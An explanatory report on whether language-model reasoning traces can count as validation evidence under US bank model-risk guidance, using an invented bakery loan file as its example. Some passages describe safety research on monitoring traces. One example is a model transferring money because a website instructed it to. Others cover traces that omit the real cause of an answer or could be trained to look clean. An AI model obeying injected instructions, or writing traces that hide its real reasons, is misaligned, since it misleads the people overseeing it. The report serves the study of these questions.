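# Whether chain-of-thought explanations can satisfy model validation requirements in banking

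## How banks validate models, and what a reasoning trace is

Model validation is the checking a bank does before it relies on a model and repeats while the model is in use. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Banks have begun to use language models for work such as summarising research for credit memos. A trace appears to give validators what they need, an account of how the model got from the documents to its answer. Whether a bank can treat that text as evidence depends much more on the standards validators apply to evidence and on how the model produces the text than on how well it reads.

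### A model that anyone can read

Banks use models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on those estimates. The harm can come from a flawed model or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose.

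This guidance does not cover generative AI. It replaced SR 11-7, which the US agencies issued in 2011. With *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The vocabulary of SR 11-7 is still used for language models. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), all at Wells Fargo, apply it component by component in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*.

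The easiest model to learn it on is the credit scorecard, a type in widespread use in consumer and small-business lending according to the Open Risk Manual's *Logistic Regression Credit Scorecard*. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each attribute and adds them up. MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* describes how a developer arrives at the points: choose candidate predictors, group each one into bands, measure how well each band separates good borrowers from bad, then fit a logistic regression to find which predictors do the job best together. The usual measure for a band is its weight of evidence:

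$$\text{WoE} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of all good borrowers who fall in the band}}{\text{share of all bad borrowers who fall in the band}}\right)$$

The regression then gives each predictor a coefficient, and the log-odds of repayment are a plain sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{WoE}_1 + \beta_2\,\text{WoE}_2 + \dots$$

For example, suppose 30% of good borrowers and 15% of bad ones have traded for more than ten years. The weight of evidence for that band is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the coefficient for years in business is 0.8, and the bank sets its scale so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment, a firm in that band gains 16 points. Suppose also that 10% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones have traded for under two years. A firm in that band loses 16 points. Two applicants who differ only in which of these bands they fall into will therefore score 32 points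 apart, say 270 and 238, and anyone with the table can see why. Because the score is calculated from the table, the table's explanation always matches how the score was produced.

### Who checks, and what they ask

Three groups inside a bank work on a model like this. Developers build and test it. Validators, whom Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the second line of defence, review the developers' results, run their own tests and decide whether the bank may use the model. Internal audit, as the Federal Reserve describes it, evaluates whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validation.

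The central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. It requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing in the organisation. A validator who finds a flaw but cannot get it fixed has not provided effective challenge. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, identifies effective challenge as the guiding principle of the 2011 text and stresses the organisational structures that give criticism some influence.

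Validation has three components. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing, and whether the developers can justify them. With the scorecard, a validator starts from the table and checks whether older firms earn more points than new ones, as expected, whether the sample contained enough young firms to support the bottom band, and what else the developers tried. A coefficient with the wrong sign would be obvious. Many models have no such table, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that for some of them, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than studying the theory. A reasoning trace, if it has a place in validation, would fit most naturally among these alternatives.

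Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. This is slow for credit. Developers typically measure repayment over 18 to 24 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The three US credit bureaus built one national score, VantageScore, by comparing about 15 million credit files from June 2003 with how the accounts had performed by June 2005. A bank can back-test a new scorecard on old files like these, but it will still wait a year or two to learn how the loans it made with the scorecard turned out. This delay is one reason early evidence about a model's inner workings is useful.

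In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeats the checks while the model is in use, because products, clients and markets change. A scorecard fitted to data from a boom may rank firms badly in a recession, even if no one has changed it.

### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces a loan recommendation, and any reasoning around it, one token at a time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the randomness can prevent the output from being fully reproducible. They also note that the model has billions of parameters and no structured input, so a validator can't look up anything like the row for years in business.

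Traces first appeared as a prompting technique, when people asked a model to think out loud and its answers improved. Developers later trained reasoning models to write a long trace before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, which in its pure form rewards a correct final answer and leaves the trace ungraded. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference in training matters for trust. They reason that an ordinary model's trace is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output, while a reasoning model's trace is under less, as long as nobody trains on it directly. Indirect pressure can still affect it.

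The trace can also be part of the computation that produces the answer. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only as written text that the model reads on its next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the trace, which acts as working memory. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model needs to write out its steps from those where it merely tends to. On an easy task, the model can work out the answer within its layers and write a trace anyway. The model can always draw on the prompt directly as well as on the trace, and the finished text does not show which one mainly determined the answer.

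So far "trace" has meant text that comes before the answer. Banks will also see the word used for two other kinds of text, both of which are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. One is a rationale requested after the model has answered. The answer is then already part of the text the model is continuing, so the rationale cannot have influenced it, and the model is only writing a likely explanation for the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses an early version of this design, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. The paper concludes that this design favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text describes the model accurately.

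The other is a summary that some commercial providers return while keeping the raw trace hidden. A second model may have written the summary. Only the raw trace could have shaped the answer, and a reader who has just the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

Researchers use three terms, often confused, to describe the quality of a reasoning trace. Faithfulness is how well the trace reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the trace is to a reader. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour.

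A courtroom example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows how plausibility and faithfulness differ. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it. In an extended version of the example, the prediction depends on the defendant's address while the explanation cites past convictions, but the phrase "unstable circumstances" appears nearly every time the address decides the result. An analyst who has noticed this pattern can identify the address-driven predictions better than from the case files alone. The text is therefore monitorable for that one property, even though it never mentions the address.

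Monitorability comes from AI safety research, and its definitions reflect that field's concern with models that take dangerous actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces on legibility, meaning whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether all the reasoning needed for the output is there. It treats faithfulness separately. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) more formally compares two ideal readers, one with the trace and one with only the prompt. The gain in accuracy from having the trace is its "uplift". A trace that only restates the loan file would have an uplift of zero, even if it were clearly written.

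Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies and so will be unfaithful somewhere. Instead, they ask how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers can assess it only through proxies, which can disagree from one task or model to the next.

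The wording of a reasoning step may reveal little about whether the step affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a trace off at successive steps, let the model finish it many times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that frequency when the step was added. In one geometry problem, two steps each remarked that there might be an error somewhere. The first had no effect, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the noise in the data would have allowed. The study used mathematics problems and mostly small models, so its numbers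 do not transfer to lending, but it may also be hard in lending to tell from reading a step whether it affected the answer.

### Evidence about a model, evidence about a decision

A validator and an auditor could use the same trace for different purposes. Validation evidence concerns the model in general, meaning whether it ranks firms sensibly across the whole loan book, including firms that have not applied yet. Audit evidence concerns something more particular, such as whether the bank declined one firm on the grounds in its records, or whether a loan officer reviewed every file that the model referred. Validation and audit remain separate jobs, although the OCC (2026) groups testing, auditability, internal audit and independent challenge under "Assurance" in a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI.

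Auditors have written down what makes evidence good. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, sets the rules for audits of US public companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* is its standard on audit evidence. The current version, as the PCAOB (2025) announced, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. It governs audits of financial statements and of the controls behind them, so it does not bind a validator, but its tests are a useful yardstick. Evidence has to be sufficient, which is a matter of quantity, and appropriate, which is a matter of relevance and reliability. Relevance is the evidence's bearing on the particular claim or control under test. Reliability depends on its source and on how the auditor came by it:

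- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- What auditors obtain directly is more reliable than what reaches them indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions.
- Before using information that the company produced, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.
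- Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Auditors can go further and reperform the procedure themselves.

Internal auditors follow a separate set of standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Before relying on another team's work, such as a validation report, they are to consider whether its conclusions rest on "sufficient, reliable, and relevant evidence". They remain responsible for their own conclusions whether or not they rely on that work.

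By this standard, the raw text of a trace is an original document. It is good evidence of what the system wrote on a given day if the bank controls its logs. It is weaker evidence of why the system made its recommendation, because it comes from the system under examination, much like a loan officer's answer when an auditor asks about a decision. Collecting more traces does not solve this, because under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and ten thousand traces from one model are evidence of the same type. Validators have a little more flexibility than auditors. O'Shaughnessy argued that the 2011 guidance suited explanation techniques because it allowed several individually inconclusive pieces of evidence to justify a modelling choice together, but that argument is for a mix of methods, each with its own weaknesses.

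### A loan file and a five-line trace

An invented case will make this concrete. A bank uses a language model to read small-business loan files. Each file holds accounts, bank statements, a credit report and a letter from the owner. The model recommends one of three things (approve, refer to a loan officer, or decline) and writes a trace. Assume for now that the trace comes before the recommendation and that the bank sees the raw text. A bakery asks for a five-year loan, and the model writes:

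1. Revenue rose from $1,170,000 to $1,240,000 last year, about 6%.
2. Cash available for loan payments is $96,000. Payments including the new loan would be $80,000 a year, a ratio of 1.20.
3. Bank policy asks for a ratio of at least 1.25, so the application falls slightly short.
4. The owner has eleven years in the trade and no missed payments. The account was overdrawn twice.
5. The shortfall is small and the record is good. Refer to a loan officer.

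An auditor can check the trace by comparing its revenue figures with the accounts, dividing 96 by 80, and looking up the policy. If everything matches, the trace's facts and arithmetic are right for this file. This check is useful because it would catch a model that invents figures, but the auditor could have got the same evidence from the file without the trace.

The claim in line 5, that a narrow miss on the ratio led to the referral, is harder to check. If it is true, the model should probably recommend approval for the same file with $104,000 of cash, a ratio of 1.30. If the model still refers the file, something else influenced the recommendation, perhaps the two overdrafts, the bakery's address or the way the owner writes. The five lines would be equally plausible in either case. A validator has to judge the model on every file the bank may give it, and so would need to know how often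 the stated reason is the actual one across many bakeries, garages and dental practices, including those where the trace looks just as sensible but the recommendation is wrong.

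## Three answers to whether a trace can count as validation evidence

A validator reading the bakery's five lines could use them as evidence, test them first, or set them aside and look at results. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, recommends traces to banks in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* because a reviewer can find faults in them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace does not explain the model and that nobody should rely on one without further checks. Others in banking think that explanation is the wrong requirement for a language model and that banks should instead test its output and limit what it may do.

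The camps overlap more than their papers' titles suggest. Hsu belongs to two of them, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the paper by Barez and colleagues and the one in which Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces.

### Traces are usable evidence

Hsu starts from banks' reason for wanting interpretability, which was to repair models that fail. When a valuation model fails, risk managers can follow the failure back to a component, perhaps a wrong trading position or a badly calibrated parameter, and fix it. He compares such models to mechanical watches. Language models can't be inspected part by part in this way, and Hsu cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a true "MRI for AI" was five years away. But he thinks a bank can get most of the benefit without one if its staff can see enough of how the system works to diagnose and repair a failure, which he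 calls actionability. Traces are one of three techniques he recommends for this, because a reviewer could in theory find the faulty step behind a wrong answer and devise a fix.

Suppose the bakery also leases its ovens for $16,000 a year and the model has missed the lease. The annual payments in line 2 should be $96,000, and the true ratio is 1.00, not 1.20. A reviewer who had only the word "refer" would not know where to look for the error. With the trace, she can see that the payments are too low, find the lease in the notes to the accounts, add an instruction about leases to the prompt, and run the model on a hundred other files that contain leases. Even a trace that describes the computation poorly can be useful here, because it can still lead her to the lease, and the rerun will show whether the fix worked.

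In Hsu's second technique, chain-of-prompts scaffolding, staff rather than the model choose the steps. They split a task into small prompts and check the output of each. His example is a money-laundering investigation in ten prompts. One is for summarising the transaction, another for marking each item on a list of red flags true or false, and the last for recommending whether the bank should file a report. Because compliance staff write the prompts, they can find the one that went wrong and revise it.

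This is an improvement on a free-form trace because the bank knows in advance which intermediate results it will get, but it doesn't show why the model made its final recommendation. By the tenth prompt, the model may have the whole transaction in its context as well as its earlier answers, and may respond to something in the transaction that none of those answers mention. In another prompt, Hsu asks for a risk score and its top five drivers "with weight percentages". The model generates those percentages as it does any other text, and nothing in the procedure measures how much each driver moved the score, so a validator should not treat them as a feature attribution.

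Agentic tracing, the last of the three, applies when several models and tools work on one task. It records which agent called which tool, what the tool returned, and what state the task was in. Much of this is better evidence than a reasoning trace, because ordinary software records it as it happens. A log entry showing that the system retrieved last year's accounts instead of this year's does not depend on the model's explanation of what it did. Hsu points out that banks rarely deploy a language model alone. They surround it with document retrieval, guardrails and other tools, and many failures will start in those components.

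Korbak and colleagues, who come from most of the leading AI laboratories and several safety institutes, defend reading traces for a different purpose, which is to catch models that misbehave. Such models often describe their misbehaviour in the trace. One of their examples, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", could have come from a bank. An automated monitor that reads traces can flag a line like this before the payment goes out. They also report that traces help developers notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model had memorised the answers or the test software had a bug. Validators run a lot of tests, so this may be one of the most practical reasons for them to read traces.

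On their argument, a trace that contains an admission or a plain mistake gives the validator a reason to investigate, but a trace that looks clean is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues warn that where a model can do without written reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety", and they recommend it only as an addition to other methods. They also call the opportunity to monitor traces fragile, because more reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable English, developers could train them to look good, and new architectures could let models reason without text. A bank that found the traces informative would have to check again after its vendor changes the model.

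An early response to concerns about what traces leave out was nostalgebraist's blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), which conceded that traces don't always reflect how a model solved a problem but objected that people drew much larger conclusions from this than it supports. Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) develops the objection in detail, arguing that the usual experiment confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. In that experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its trace never mentions the hint, they mark the trace unfaithful. But a model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, so any readable text about it has to leave most of it out.

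They support this with other tests. When they replaced the whole trace with three dots, the answer changed for many traces that had failed the hint test, so those traces still mattered. They also found that a trace can carry part of the hint's influence without naming the hint. In the bakery's case, a model that reacts to the address might write more about the overdrafts, and that text might then push it towards a referral. The trace would be part of the cause but would not mention the address.

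The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces is sound, but it helps a researcher more than a bank. If the address influenced the recommendation, the validator needs to know, whichever kind of trace omitted it. She also can't count on finding the omission by collecting more traces. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question, the professor's opinion appeared in more of them, but hints placed in metadata or visual markers mostly went unmentioned. An address or a writing style is probably more like those hints than like a professor's opinion.

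### The loan officer's memo

Banks already act on written reasons that may not be the real ones. A loan officer writes a credit memo and a committee reads it, but nobody can check it against what the officer actually thought. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions, a finding from which Barez and colleagues draw a cautionary lesson. It can seem unfair to require proof that a model's stated reasons are its real ones when banks have never had such proof for their staff.

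One good argument is that a committee judges the case in the memo and has little need to judge the officer's psychology. If the bakery's ratio is 1.20 and the policy requires 1.25, those are proper grounds for a referral, whatever first made the officer hesitate. Barez and colleagues report a similar view among researchers who regard traces as a useful proxy. A medical model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training and then justify it from the textbook, but a doctor could still use the textbook reasoning to verify the diagnosis. By the same logic, once a loan officer has checked the model's figures and agreed with them, the reasons based on those figures become the bank's own.

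But most borderline files, including the bakery's, contain proper grounds for more than one decision. A model could refer bakeries in one part of town and approve very similar ones in another, citing true figures and proper grounds each time. An officer who checked each file separately would agree with nearly every decision but miss the pattern, which would show up only when files were compared.

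A committee can also ask a loan officer why the overdrafts mattered this week when they didn't last week, compare the answer with earlier memos, and withdraw the officer's lending authority if the answers are unconvincing. The officer knows this when writing the memo. A bank can ask a language model the same question, but it will get only a rationale written after the fact. Nobody can discipline the model either, so responsibility has to rest with whoever approved its use and whoever signed the loan.

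The comparison between a trace and a credit memo fails most clearly as an argument about validation, because a memo supports one loan and does not validate the officer who wrote it. The bank relies on the officer because of their training, their lending limit, colleagues' reviews of their past files, and how their loans turned out. Even a trace as good as the best memo would belong in the loan file, and the bank would still need other reasons to trust the model.

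In one respect, a model is much easier to examine than a person. The bank can run the bakery's file through the model a hundred times, changing only the address, whereas a loan officer would remember the file from earlier readings. If the bank holds the model only to the standard it applies to memos, it gives up this test.

### A trace does not explain the model

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it meets three conditions. It must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows correct standards of reasoning, whether from logic or law. It must be causally relevant, so an assertion fails the test if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. And it must be complete, meaning that it discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion. They don't apply this last condition very strictly, and accept that a trace can be useful without matching the computation step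 for step.

To check the causal condition in the bakery case, a validator would rewrite line 3 so that the ratio comfortably meets the bank's policy, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still refers the application. If it does, that would suggest the stated shortfall had little effect on the original referral.

The condition of sound procedure is less suited to a bank. A model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately would fail the condition, even though such a report is what a validator hopes to find. It is better for a validator to ask separately whether the reasoning is good and whether the trace reports it accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" only for the accuracy of the report.

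Their evidence comes from other people's experiments. Some of it concerns hints and biases that change an answer without appearing in the trace. Silent error correction bears most directly on Hsu's proposal. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The trace doesn't show the correction. A reviewer looking for the faulty step would find one, but fixing it would not change the answer, which did not depend on it.

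Barez and colleagues think the architecture is part of the cause. A transformer processes information in many components at once and often has more than one path to the same answer, but a trace is a sequence and can follow at most one of those paths. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might recall a memorised answer, calculate it and recognise a similar problem, all at the same time. If the written step "144 = 12 × 12" is removed, the model still answers 12, so it did not need that step, even though the step was true and relevant.

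This part of the argument is less secure than the experiments. The paper acknowledges that the evidence about models' inner workings is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models. It also presents the opposing view, that on hard problems the trace is part of the computation, and agrees that this would be a reason to judge faithfulness task by task. A trace could then be informative about a long cash-flow calculation but nearly useless about whether a bakery with borderline credit should get a loan.

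They also measured how often researchers treat traces as explanations. They collected 1,000 preprints, posted between April 2024 and June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. A program selected the four most relevant passages from each paper, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, classified them. In 24.4% of the papers, researchers presented chain-of-thought as making their own model or dataset interpretable. Another 3.4% called it interpretable without building on the claim, and the combined share showed no clear decline over the period. The claim was more common in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous driving (17 of 27). In law, one of four papers made it, but that sample is too small to support a conclusion.

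Manual classification of 100 of the papers matched GPT-4o's on 83%. That is good enough for a rough estimate, although GPT-4o's prompt began with the statement that chain-of-thought is not interpretable, which may have affected its answers. The survey had no category for finance, but it does show that the habit is common among people who build these systems. A validator may well meet it in a vendor's documentation, where "explainable" may mean only that the product prints its reasoning.

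An unfaithful trace can mislead a validator as it would Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, and may leave her worse off than having no trace. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the trace debug the wrong failure. In a bank, a validator with no trace knows that she doesn't know why the model referred the bakery, and will probably start changing things in the file to find out. A validator with the five-line trace already has an answer, so if the address was the real cause, she may spend her time rewording the instruction about the ratio. Every file in the bank's records also contains a respectable reason for the decision, which makes the pattern harder to notice than if the records contained no reasons.

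The danger depends on how the validator uses the trace. Using it in place of other tests does harm, but it can save a lot of time if it helps the validator decide what to test, and a rerun would soon show whether a fix based on it had worked. How validators behave in practice is an open question, and Barez and colleagues list studies of how traces affect users' trust as future work.

The paper's recommendations are milder than its title. It recommends keeping traces for communication, no longer treating them as sufficient, and adding causal tests, such as removing or paraphrasing a step to see whether the answer changes. It distinguishes a causal trace, whose steps demonstrably affect the answer, from a faithful one, which must also report the other factors that affect the answer. A causal trace is the more realistic goal for a bank. It would show that the ratio affected the bakery's referral,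 but it would not rule out that the address did too.

### Test the results, set limits and keep controls

Some bankers see no point in trying to validate a large general-purpose model. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), a Risk.net commentary published after US regulators left generative AI out of their new guidance, quotes an unnamed head of AI at a global bank: "You cannot validate a foundation model." The remark was about Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. Most banks had classed Copilot and similar tools as productivity aids and so avoided validating them. SR 11-7 called for evidence of conceptual soundness and for backtests, which are both hard to produce for a system that seldom gives the same answer twice. But at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were validating such tools by default.

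An approach that suits an assistant that drafts emails may not suit a system that reads loan files. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi whom Risk.net also interviewed, agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but he would still have banks classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models and validate them before use. The application is easier to validate because a bank can test one prompt on one kind of file with three permitted recommendations, whereas it cannot test everything a language model might do. Sharma accepts that testing cannot be exhaustive and would add a library of approved prompts and a human reviewer, whom he considers the most important control against invented content. He says his framework is based on testing, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot evaluate them.

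Hsu also belongs in this group because he values traces as a means to good outcomes, not as explanations. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* describes his approach as "decision-focused", and he has asked regulators to make clear that banks need not explain the inner workings of black-box models. In his summary of the underlying working paper, *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025), he proposes that banks structure their use of AI so that they can fix problems when they arise. Some interpretability researchers now use similar language. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs criteria for judging its methods more than it needs new methods, and that the criterion should be actionability. Fazl Barez also led the paper against treating traces as explanations.

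Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. If he is right, banks do not have to wait for a science of interpreting language models before showing that a particular use is safe. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* similarly emphasizes how a model's outputs shape decisions and reach customers. The OCC's framework of November 2026 also allows banks to classify uses by their possible consequences and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

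The bakery's lender might start such a validation with a thousand old loan files. Staff would check how often the model copies a figure wrongly, miscalculates the ratio or misapplies the policy. They would run each file several times to see whether the recommendation stays the same, and change the address or the style of the owner's letter to see whether the recommendation changes. The bank might then limit the model to loans under $250,000, require a loan officer's review before it declines anyone, and record how often officers overrule it. None of these steps requires a trace, and changing the address is a more direct way to answer the question the five lines left open than reading them.

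Loans are still a hard case for this approach because the most important result can take two years to arrive. A vendor may replace a language model well before then, so the bank would learn how good the model's recommendations were only after it could no longer use the model.

A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 firms apply and the bank lends to the 700 its model approves. Two years later 35 have defaulted, a rate of 5%, which looks fine. If 6% of the other 300 would have defaulted, the bank turned away 282 sound firms for almost no benefit. If 40% would have, it avoided 120 bad loans but also turned away 180 sound firms. The bank's loan book looks the same in both cases. Outcomes analysis can therefore show that a model is too generous, but it can hardly detect one that is too strict, whether with all applicants or with one group of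 them.

Old files only partly solve this. A backtest on them includes outcomes only for firms that the bank's previous methods approved. A language model's training text may also describe what happened after the loans were made, such as a recession or the collapse of a local employer, so the model may score well by using information that was not available at the time. Banks can look up how declined applicants repaid other lenders, though the terms will have differed and some applicants never borrowed. They can also lend to a small random sample of firms they would otherwise decline, which gives much cleaner evidence but costs money.

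Experienced loan officers can judge the model's recommendations immediately, and a bank will probably use their agreement as a proxy for repayment. But their agreement doesn't show whether borrowers repay, and a model that has learned the officers' blind spots will score very well on this measure.

These gaps make evidence about a model's workings more valuable, but they don't make a trace more faithful. A bank that tests only results may still end up relying on traces without having decided to, because a human reviewer has to read something. If the loan officer who approves each recommendation spends most of the time on the model's five lines, the control Sharma considers most important depends on how accurately those lines describe the file and how willing the officer is to look beyond them. A US lender must also give declined applicants its reasons, so it cannot avoid explanation altogether.

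### Where the answers part

Most people in this dispute accept that traces are incomplete and that a bank should test its models. They part on four questions:

1. What do supervisors require? If a bank has to show why a model's design and reasoning are sound, good results will not be enough, and it will need some evidence about how the model works. If supervisors mainly want proof that a use is safe and under control, a trace is one optional tool among several.
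2. Are traces faithful? Hsu can tolerate a good deal of unfaithfulness as long as reviewers find and fix errors. A validator who wants to cite the trace as the reason for a recommendation can tolerate very little.
3. Are they faithful on bank tasks? Much of the research uses mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which have right answers. A borderline loan file contains several reasonable considerations that point in different directions, and a model may be able to weigh them without writing anything down.
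4. Can a bank obtain the traces and test them? Removing a step, or changing line 3 and letting the model continue, takes the raw text and some control over how the model runs. A bank that gets only a vendor's summary can do neither, though it can still change the address in the file and see what the model recommends.

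## What US bank supervisors ask for

US supervisors' requirements for using chain-of-thought traces as validation evidence are now hard to determine. SR 11-7, the guidance on which banks built their validation practice, is no longer in force. Its April 2026 replacement does not cover generative AI, and the framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 creates no expectations for banks. This section starts with SR 11-7 because it is still the source of established practice and describes good evidence in detail.

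### The 2011 standard

SR 11-7 consists of a five-page Federal Reserve letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and a 21-page attachment issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017. Neither document mentions artificial intelligence or uses the words "explainability" or "interpretability". The agencies did, however, strictly limit whose claims a validator could accept without checking.

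The Federal Reserve and OCC made effective challenge depend partly on incentives, which are better if the person criticising a model did not build it, does not use it and has no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation work, but an independent party had to review it critically and carry out further checks. The agencies called the developer an important source of information but not "an objective or sole source" for judging the model's quality.

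By that standard, a trace can't support a validator's conclusion by itself, since it is no more independent than the developer. A developer can also tell the validator what she tried, what failed and why she settled on this version, none of which appears in the bakery's five-line trace.

To assess conceptual soundness, the agencies wanted evidence for the choices behind a model, including its theory, data, variables and assumptions, and a comparison with alternatives. A bank that buys a language model chooses the model, the prompt, the documents in each file and the three permitted recommendations, but not the model's architecture or training data. The bank's developers can justify these choices by testing alternatives, such as a prompt that leaves out the owner's letter. A trace doesn't justify the choices, because it is an output of the system they produced.

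Traces are more useful in testing. The agencies wanted test records to include "detailed analysis of informative samples", and a trace makes that analysis quicker. Suppose the model and the loan officers disagree on 60 of 1,000 old files. A validator who reads those 60 traces may find that in 25 of them the model took revenue from the owner's forecast instead of the accounts. She can confirm each case by opening the file, so it hardly matters whether the trace accurately described the model's computation.

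To test whether a stated reason is the real one, the validator would need sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output, and doesn't require reading a trace. The agencies recommended it for development, validation and monitoring, wherever it suited the model. The bakery has $96,000 of cash for payments of $80,000. If the policy ratio drives the recommendation, as line 5 implies, raising the cash by $1,000 at a time should change "refer" to "approve" at about $100,000, where the ratio reaches 1.25. A change at $97,000 would suggest that the model is applying some other rule, and a recommendation that flips back and forth would suggest that it is unstable. The agencies also advised varying several inputs together, which might show that the overdrafts matter only when the ratio is below policy.

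As part of ongoing monitoring, banks were to study overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output, and find out why they happened. A trace can help with this even if it is unfaithful, because a loan officer who overrules the model can mark the line she disagrees with. If officers mark the line about annual payments in 30 of 50 overrides, the developers can start by checking how the model handles those payments.

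A trace adds little to outcomes analysis, which the agencies said was meant "to test the model, not individual forecast values". Because some forecasts take a long time to mature, the agencies wanted banks to use early-warning measures in the meantime, to supplement back-testing but not replace it. For loans, such a measure might be the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first six months. The share of traces that a reviewer finds sensible would not qualify, because it measures the writing rather than how the loans perform.

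Traces seem most likely to help with the 2011 demand for documentation. The agencies wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. An auditor who has never seen the system can read a trace, but each trace covers only one loan file. After reading ten thousand of them, she would know a lot about how the model writes about loans. She still might not know that it does badly with seasonal businesses, or that the software drops everything after page 100 of a file, unless someone had tested for these problems and recorded the results. The prompts, the model version, the test results and a list of known failures, with a few traces as examples, would come much closer to meeting the demand.

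SR 11-7 also gives a reason to validate the trace itself. The agencies described a model as having a component that takes in data and assumptions, another that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into information the business can use. Banks were to validate all three and check that reports drawn from a model's outputs were accurate, complete and informative. A trace that a loan officer reads before approving a loan serves as such a report. It is inaccurate if it gives the bakery's ratio as 1.20 when the accounts support 1.00, and incomplete if it omits that the address influenced the recommendation. The validator has to check the trace for these faults before using it as evidence of anything else.

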